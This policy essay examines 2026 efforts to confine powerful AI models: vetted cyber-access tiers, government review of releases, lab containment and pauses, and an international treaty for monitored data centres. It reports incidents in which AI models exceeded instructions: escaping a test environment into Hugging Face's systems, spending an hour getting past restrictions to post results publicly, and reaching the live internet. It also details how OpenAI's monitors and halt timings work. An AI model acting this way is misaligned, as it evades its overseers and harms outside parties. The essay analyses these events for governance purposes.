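The company then began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could learn it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale might have prevented the June shutdown. However, the proposed standard is voluntary, and developers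 will have an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of their own models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

OpenAI had a new model nearly ready when this happened. On 26 June it released the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws. In trials on web browsers, it found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

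Officials asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, but no order compelled it to. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would show them powerful models up to 30 days before release. The scheme did not exist yet. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the vetting as OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners.

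The restriction lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions, and the company began the general release on 9 July (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. He also confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government equity stake, which would give the government a financial interest in a company whose releases it was reviewing.

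Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Their complaint holds even if officials chose the 20 customers well, because a refused company had no published standard to meet and nowhere to appeal.

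### A public model and a fuller one

Anthropic made the arrangement it had tried on 9 June its normal practice. Its current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model with different safeguards, and only organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use the Mythos version for security or biological research. Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third as much as Mythos Preview did, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the model.

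Since October, security teams have applied for access through a standing program with three levels, and the original Glasswing members are moving to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
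| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

A bug hunter working alone can get Defense access with a passport and perhaps a live selfie. For Red Team access, a testing firm must provide evidence such as an industry accreditation, and attest that it runs background checks and limits its computers' outgoing connections. This approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to use the model on a customer's behalf, and the customer may not send the model prompts or see its raw answers. If a Red Team or Specialized customer exceeds its user limit, all its users lose the extra access until the customer is back under the limit. These conditions should make leaks less likely, though several depend on the applicant's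 word. The rules also forbid some uses at every level, including extortion and election interference.

Anthropic has extended the scheme to its cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, and now asks for verification before relaxing their safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 is a public model below the Mythos class, but with its safeguards off it scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Restricting only Mythos models would therefore have left out a model that scored higher than an earlier Mythos.

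OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber risk. It gave this rating after the model found two previously unknown flaws in testing and combined them into an attack. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported on 1 September that a public version would follow soon, with the strongest cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might pause or stop innocent tasks, including some unrelated to security.

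In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to be better at security work and to refuse less of it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a small number of customers through the part of its Daybreak programme that covers simulated attacks. Another part covers defensive tasks. Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

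Training a separate model for approved users limits what someone can gain by defeating the safeguards on the widely released model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so anyone who defeats every safeguard on Fable has Mythos, whereas someone who does that to Astra still lacks whatever GPT-6 Cyber learned in its extra training. This advantage is limited, since Astra is dangerous enough to be rated Critical without the extra training.

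### How much time defenders gained

Glasswing gave its first partners nine weeks with the model before Anthropic released a similar one, Fable, to the public. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a single flaw. Nine weeks was enough for a large company with its own engineers to do a great deal, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But a volunteer who maintained a widely used program might have received a first report in May and still been working on it when Fable came out. Fable's safeguards reduced the danger, but a rival, OpenAI, had a comparable model on general sale by 9 July.

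A patch also protects only those who install it. Hospitals and factories often run old software for months because an update might break something, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that concluded companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

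One round of repairs was not enough. OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and wrote working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux. Some of these flaws may have been in new code, but a better model probably also finds flaws that the last one missed. If so, defenders would need a head start with each new generation of models, which is an argument for a permanent scheme like Anthropic's over a single emergency project.

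The early access was still useful. The model found thousands of serious flaws, which would be dangerous even if the model stayed confined, and the partners began fixing theirs before such models were on sale. But the number of attacks that Glasswing prevented is unknown, because it is unclear how many of the repaired flaws criminals would otherwise have found and used.

### Who was left out

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In early June, about 200 had them. The gap mattered much more for code that only one organisation runs than for widely used software that the partners maintained. A repair to Linux or Firefox also protects a small clinic outside Glasswing, but no partner was going to check a booking system that the clinic had paid a local firm to write.

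Security companies outside the programme also had a commercial grievance. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to the models as a new source of competitive advantage and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. The developers were choosing among companies that were also their customers, partners or competitors. Anthropic's first group included Amazon, one of its largest investors, and Google, which makes rival models. Both run so much of the internet's software that any sensible list would have included them, but a borderline applicant could not know whether commercial ties had affected the decision.

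The October rules are an improvement on lobbying. They specify what evidence applicants should provide and roughly how long a decision on the lower two levels should take, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. The rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

For the highest level, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, whose officials may well know of threats that the company does not. But a Brazilian electricity company that wants to test its own grid with the model's full abilities now has to satisfy the US government, which in June barred all foreigners from using the model.

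## AI laboratories and data centres as the only permitted sites

Until a new model has customers, its developer relies on a site restriction, running the model on the company's own computers and letting only staff use it. Vetting customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their most dangerous cyber models, matters only after that stage. Some researchers want governments to apply a similar site restriction worldwide by allowing large AI computers only in data centres that foreign inspectors can enter.

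### Risks before release

Before an AI company sells its strongest models, its staff use them extensively to write code and run experiments. This can give a model access to sensitive internal systems and sometimes to the internet. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, for this reason, it had regarded internal use and its most advanced training runs as the riskiest work.

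Safeguards are often weaker inside the laboratory. A company testing how well a model can hack has to switch some of them off, since otherwise the test would partly measure the safeguards. The model is then at its most dangerous, and little except the test environment contains it. In July 2026, OpenAI models left such an environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

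That month OpenAI also described, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an unreleased model that some staff were using for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access to it. In one case, OpenAI says, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour getting past its restrictions and posted them on a public site, a step that earlier models had given up on. Limited staff use was worthwhile because it revealed the problem before customers had the model. But it was a trial with real consequences, and it could affect people outside the company who had not agreed to take part.

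Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI laboratories. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in late September OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Separately, the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The incidents do not seem to have exposed any private information, but the public learned about them only weeks or months later.

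In November OpenAI began a pilot in which four research groups, including Transluce, assess its models on its premises (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms cover disputes, conflicts of interest and what the groups may publish. The pilot lets outsiders see much more, though only at OpenAI's invitation.

### The August and September pauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. No model was rated Critical until Astra in September 2026 (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*), so the rule did not apply to any model when the Hugging Face incident happened.

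Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let this work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced that pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

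OpenAI's new rules required stronger isolation for code that models write, and networks designed so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. They also extended monitoring, which had not covered all training and use with tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. An hour could pass before they do, which is how long the model in July took to get past its restrictions. The monitoring also uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to cut it back.

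The boundary failed again a month later. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it got onto the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. The pause ended on 1 October, though OpenAI expects it will need to pause again as AI develops.

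These incidents led OpenAI to change how a model moves towards release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning at the frontier. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, like those California requires from robotaxi companies, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each more capable model behaves in new ways.

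By November, the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a model to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually attack the containment to find gaps. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person or system must first notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI also still judges its own models. Under the 2025 framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice.

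Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. It argued that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). There is some reason to doubt that argument, because an Anthropic model also got into other organisations' systems that summer.

### Whether EU law covers internal testing

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The requests concerned the Hugging Face incident and the Anthropic one, in which a recent model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had considered the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported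 that the Commission was assessing their replies by 6 December and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and an internal test of an unreleased model seems to fit that description well. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers has real-world effects. A court might read the phrase as covering planned trials, such as a hospital's test of diagnostic software, and not a test that was supposed to stay contained. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale.

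The summer's incidents showed that a model can hurt people outside the laboratory before its release, which weakens the case for the exemption. If the exemption does apply, the AI Act covers the version of a model with all its safeguards, but not the version engineers test without them. Ordinary laws on hacking and damages would still apply, but mostly after the harm was done.

### Cryptography research for a small team

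The US government has tried to restrict work on one subject, the mathematics behind encryption, even inside the laboratories. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their work on it was advancing much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages, so a general method of breaking it would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

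The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency, which protects the government's communications and intercepts those of other countries, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. Any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the results. The administration had been discussing the subject privately with the companies since the summer. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

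In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. According to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026), the NSA is now considering tighter restrictions.

Restricting the work to a small team makes theft less likely, because fewer people and computers hold the results. It doesn't prevent another laboratory from finding the same mathematics, and at least three companies have already made progress on it. The restriction therefore mainly gives banks and governments more time to switch to stronger encryption, which the NSA has publicly urged them to do. But it could slow that switch if the team withheld details that defenders needed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful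 disclosure but against slowing the research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay with one country or a few laboratories.

### Monitored data centres worldwide

OpenAI and Anthropic can only confine their own models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would cover every country. They fear that AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks could cause human extinction. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

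The draft treaty limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations used. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers could keep using models they had already built, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The 10^24 limit is a thousand times lower than the cap Aguirre proposes, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already exceeded it with about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and they want a margin in case training methods improve.

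To enforce these limits, the treaty would require every cluster of chips above a certain size to be in a declared and monitored data centre. The size limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000, so hardly any hobbyist would own a larger cluster. The researchers assume that each chip completes about 10^15 useful operations a second, which gives a simple formula for how long a training run takes:

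time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 10^15)

The table applies it to clusters of different sizes, and adds the date by which the researchers expect authorities to have registered them.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
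| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |

A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Smaller clusters would usually move to a monitored site, and their owners would use them remotely. An undeclared cluster would break the rules whatever its purpose, as an undeclared uranium mine would have under the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme.

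Large sites are easy to find because satellites can see their power lines and waste heat. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, at about 700 watts each, needs 70 megawatts. A cluster of sixteen needs about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, the authorities would have to rely on sales records, informants and undercover purchases. Sales records would miss many chips, since the researchers estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The deadlines in their draft also conflict, because the treaty text gives countries 120 days to move every covered cluster, while the timetable allows two years to find the smallest.

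New chips should be easier to track because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory until it reached a declared data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

### What an inspector would check

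Suppose a company wants to train a model to read medical scans, using 5 × 10^22 operations in a declared data centre with 2,000 H100s. Inspectors first compare the chips in the building with a register that the government updates at least every 90 days. They count broken chips too, because these stay on the register until officials certify their destruction. Moving any chip to another site requires 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval.

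The company then hands over its training code, its data and an estimate of how many operations the training run will use. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method could be a sign of banned research. They can examine the data under supervision but can't take it away.

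The run takes about seven hours. Cameras and sensors record the data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. Inspectors compare these records with the company's stated plan, and can later repeat part of the run to see whether it gives the same result. The coalition can also ask for copies of the model at different stages and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The chips would mostly run existing models for users. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, so inspectors could require slow cables that make a large training run impractical. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

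Inspectors could also visit an undeclared site if they had credible evidence against it. The host country would have to let them in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, each visit would need the unanimous approval of the coalition's executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own secret site, which is a serious weakness in the plan. The researchers also expect each country to watch the other with its own satellites and spies, but those may not show what is happening inside a building.

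### Restrictions on research

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Governments would ban or monitor work on training general models more efficiently, training across many small sites, and making faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and follow their careers. Auditors from the United States and China could work inside organisations that used to do AI research.

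Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. The coalition could also let developers of self-driving cars and medical technology exceed the training limit under supervision. The plan therefore combines a site restriction with a domain restriction. But the line between permitted and banned research would be hard to draw, because a more efficient way to train a model on medical scans may also work for a general model.

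### A single shared laboratory

Other proposals would let the dangerous work continue but move it to one place. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure laboratory under international control that would be the only place allowed to build the most advanced AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has described a looser version called a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together.

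A shared laboratory would give countries less reason to race, because all members would benefit from its work. Inspectors could watch its research closely, though they would still have to monitor data centres elsewhere for members' secret rival projects. But the laboratory would keep building more capable models, so everyone's safety would depend on its containment, and OpenAI's containment failed twice in three months. Its scientists would learn the methods and could take them home, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did with centrifuge designs.

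Scher and colleagues object that nobody yet knows how to make such models safe, and an international body would not know either. They would stop the work first. Their plan includes a shared project under global monitoring only later, as one of the conditions that might have to be met before countries lifted the restrictions.

### Objections and replies

A system that tracks computers and researchers could help an authoritarian government. The researchers proposing it accept this, but think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest limiting the authorities' powers and making their work more open. This reasonably answers fears about a single company, but not fears about the United States and China, which would be in charge and could, under the draft treaty, agree between themselves to amend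 it for every member.

A host government might also be tempted to leave the treaty and seize the chips in a large data centre. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Destroying all AI chips would avoid this danger, since building a new supply might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reject that option because it would also end the safe uses of AI, and they trust that good monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough. They see an advantage in concentrating the chips because other countries would know exactly what to disable, but an attack on a data centre could endanger people living nearby.

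Some states would refuse to join. Members would stop selling them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could then use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The researchers think a US pause without China would gain only about six months, and a pause by both countries without wider enforcement perhaps a couple of years, so the plan depends on these measures. They might work against a small country, but a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

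Developers might divide a large training run among many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips could in principle reach 10^24 operations in about a week, though slow connections would lengthen the run. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and bans research on how to train this way. These rules outlaw the practice but do not make it much easier to detect. The researchers rely partly on whistleblowers, who are more likely to come forward if many people take part.

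Their plan also assumed that governments would act before anyone had trained a dangerous model. In 2025 they judged that running existing models did not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence enough to be a concern, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that more capable models would require much more intrusive checks on everyday use. OpenAI's Astra is one such model, so inspectors at a data centre that runs it would need to know what people ask it to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new model.

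## Commercial and political pressure on the boundaries

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to stop countries from cheating. But the people in charge chose to enlarge many of the boundaries described so far. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for the two restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos-class models.

| Boundary | Who could widen it | Who gained from widening | How long it lasted | Evidence required |
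|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen laboratories | Laboratory heads and biosafety committees | Researchers, vaccine makers | Decades, still in force | A risk assessment for each agent and task |
| Nuclear and export-controlled sites | Governments | Chipmakers, data centre owners, allies | US limits on chipmaking equipment: since October 2022, with exemptions for Korean plants until the end of 2025 | A review of each site; for the UAE in 2026, mainly a promise to enforce controls |
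| Financial sandboxes | The regulator | Start-ups and their investors | About six months per test | A report on the test and an application for full authorisation |
| AI sandboxes and pilots | The supervising authority | Developers | Utah's acne pilot: a doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions | In Utah, the number of patients treated |
| Robotaxis in California | Two state agencies | Operators and passengers | Cruise's first limits: 14 months | A safety case, test miles and a passenger safety plan |
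| Single-subject models | The company running the model | The same company | No fixed term | Usually none |
| Mythos-class models: Anthropic's restriction | Anthropic | Anthropic and its customers | 63 days | Anthropic's own judgement of its safeguards |
| Mythos-class models: export order | US Commerce Department | Anthropic and its customers | 18 days | No published standard |
| AI laboratories | The developer | The developer | OpenAI's September pause: 11 days | The company's own safety review |

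Apart from the export order, the boundaries that ended soonest were those where the company that gained from widening the boundary also decided whether doing so was safe. Laboratory heads also choose their own biosafety levels, but they have almost no financial incentive to release a virus. The comparison is rough, because AI models change much faster than pathogens or cars, which would make any boundary around them end sooner.

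### Widening on evidence and widening under pressure

Widening the boundaries is reasonable if good results led to it and bad results would have prevented it. As signs of this, an outsider can look for whether those in charge set the conditions in advance and whether someone with no stake in the answer checked that they were met.

California expanded Waymo's permitted area under published conditions, which two agencies applied. Waymo's crash record strongly supports the expansion on city streets, but supports it much less on the freeways and rural roads the company may now use. Formal conditions do not guarantee a safe expansion, however. One of the same agencies opened all of San Francisco to Cruise less than two months before the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service.

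Politics did more to change the limits on chips. South Korea's government pressed for the exemption that Samsung and SK Hynix received, and the next American administration withdrew it, calling it a "loophole". Most of the reasons the US government gave for the UAE's upgrade concerned the alliance between the two countries.

Fable 5 is harder to classify. In April Anthropic had made such a release conditional on better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would matter less. The condition was sensible, but it didn't specify how well the safeguards had to perform. By June the company had some evidence that they worked. In tests where nobody tried to evade the new classifiers, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. An outside partner also sent Fable harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and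 Fable complied with none of the requests.

Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", and it accepted overly broad filters to do so. It charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* points out that the company had just filed to sell shares while calling for a global mechanism to slow frontier AI. Anthropic had gathered real evidence, but it alone decided that the evidence was enough, and it had a strong financial interest in that decision.

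The end of the export order looks more like a bargain than a response to improved safeguards. By Anthropic's account, government testers had found the old safeguards very strong too. By the time the order ended, Anthropic had also offered officials expanded early access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, explains that the company would want to settle because it relied heavily on federal contracts and its plans to sell shares would suffer if the government could switch off its models at will.

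Bove reports that earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Within a few months, another department penalised Anthropic for restricting its models too little.

### What waiting costs

A company with little to sell loses little by holding back a model. According to Bau (2026), an AI researcher, OpenAI had nothing really at stake when it withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, and the decision felt like theatre to him. He took the restriction of Mythos Preview more seriously.

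An example with invented figures shows how a rival changes the decision. Companies A and B can each earn $50 million a month from a new model that also helps criminals. The first such model on the market causes $200 million of harm a month. Each additional one adds only $20 million, because most criminals already have what they need. Company A counts harm to other people as its own loss.

| Situation | Harm avoided by waiting a month | Revenue lost by waiting | Result |
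|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has the model | $200 million | $50 million | A waits |
| B has released an equivalent | $20 million | $50 million | A releases |
| A law makes both A and B wait | $220 million | $100 million | Both wait, and the harm avoided exceeds the cost |
| The law binds A and B, but a company abroad releases an equivalent | $40 million | $100 million | The law costs more than it saves |

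B's release removes nine-tenths of the benefit of waiting but none of the drawbacks, so A behaves differently even though its values and model are the same.

If B were equally conscientious and each company could see that the other was waiting, they would not need a law, because neither would want to cause the first $200 million of harm. But if B counts only a fifth of the harm it does, it weighs $40 million of harm against a $50 million gain and releases its model whatever A does, and A follows. A company in A's position has good reason to ask for a law while continuing to release models. The example leaves out the good that a model does for its users, which may exceed what they pay, and nobody can estimate the harm this precisely.

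Anthropic's latest delay seems to contradict the example, because the company acted alone. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. No particular incident prompted this. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so the immediate cost was small, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose on the news. The brief rise suggests, though only weakly, that investors can tolerate a short wait.

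Anthropic's chief executive also thinks that caution can benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". In the example, A would keep waiting after B's release if its caution attracted staff and customers worth more than $30 million to it.

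Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he wants legislation. His outline includes outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration, complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026). California's DMV already regulates robotaxis, and Waymo has expanded rapidly under it. A greater worry is that large companies might shape rules that only they can afford to follow. Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. Those exemptions protect start-ups, but if training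 becomes cheap enough, an exempt company could release an equivalent system, which would make it pointless for other companies to wait.

### Competition between jurisdictions

A law that binds every company in one country can still leave its government in A's position. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore proposes an immediate pause, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If negotiations failed, however, Lifland too would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China.

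Lobbying can weaken a boundary even without foreign competition. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that pressure from developers of large models left the EU's AI Act with stricter rules for some specialised systems than for general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on a patient's eye. The comparison overstates the difference, because the Act also imposes separate duties on general models. Still, a company that names a sensitive domain may take on obligations it could avoid by describing its product vaguely.

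### Whether general agents outcompete narrow tools

The pressure to widen a domain restriction also depends on how much more a general, independent system is worth than a narrow one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern expects the difference to be large. He contrasts agent AI, which acts by itself, with "tool AI" in Karnofsky's sense, which is software that leaves a person to act.

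Part of his argument is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the total time the part takes, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose software drafts a prescription in one minute and a doctor takes four minutes to check it, so *p* is 0.2. Even infinitely fast software would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast, so an owner who wants more than that has to remove the doctor. People can also become the weaker partner. Gwern says that in contests where a person and a chess program play together, human judgement once helped a great deal, but from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the person on the other team had made a mistake.

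Gwern also thinks agents learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and which experiment to run next. He adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. That is true only if the agent has learned when not to act, and the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July had not learned this.

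El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the opposite case, mainly on security grounds. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many kinds of task, so a huge, complicated system that offers one service still counts as specialised. They argue that malicious material is hard to spot in the enormous, mixed collections of text a general model learns from, and that accepting long prompts gives attackers more opportunity to jailbreak it. Engineers can study a narrow component thoroughly and deny it access to anything it doesn't need. SHA-256, a standard function for checking that data has not changed, became a trusted part of most modern software after decades of such study.

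The economist David Ricardo argued that a less capable producer is still worth employing at what it does relatively best. By this logic, a company might leave routine work to a cheap narrow model even if a general one did everything better, because the capacity to run the general one is limited. This fits the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once the company had enough computing capacity.

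The strongest opposing evidence is a statistical result called Stein's paradox. Someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the total expected error by pooling the data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this but reply that pooling can take more computing power and gives one poisoned source a wider influence.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI should specialize because resources are limited. They reason that a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should outperform one that divides the same capacity among many, and that training on conflicting tasks can make a model worse at each. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is less relevant here because the tasks that customers pay for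 have much in common, while the theorem covers every conceivable problem. The researchers accept that training on related tasks together can help.

Their proposal would also do little for confinement. They define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns. The owner of such a system could widen its domain just by giving it something new to learn.

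### What companies buy in 2026

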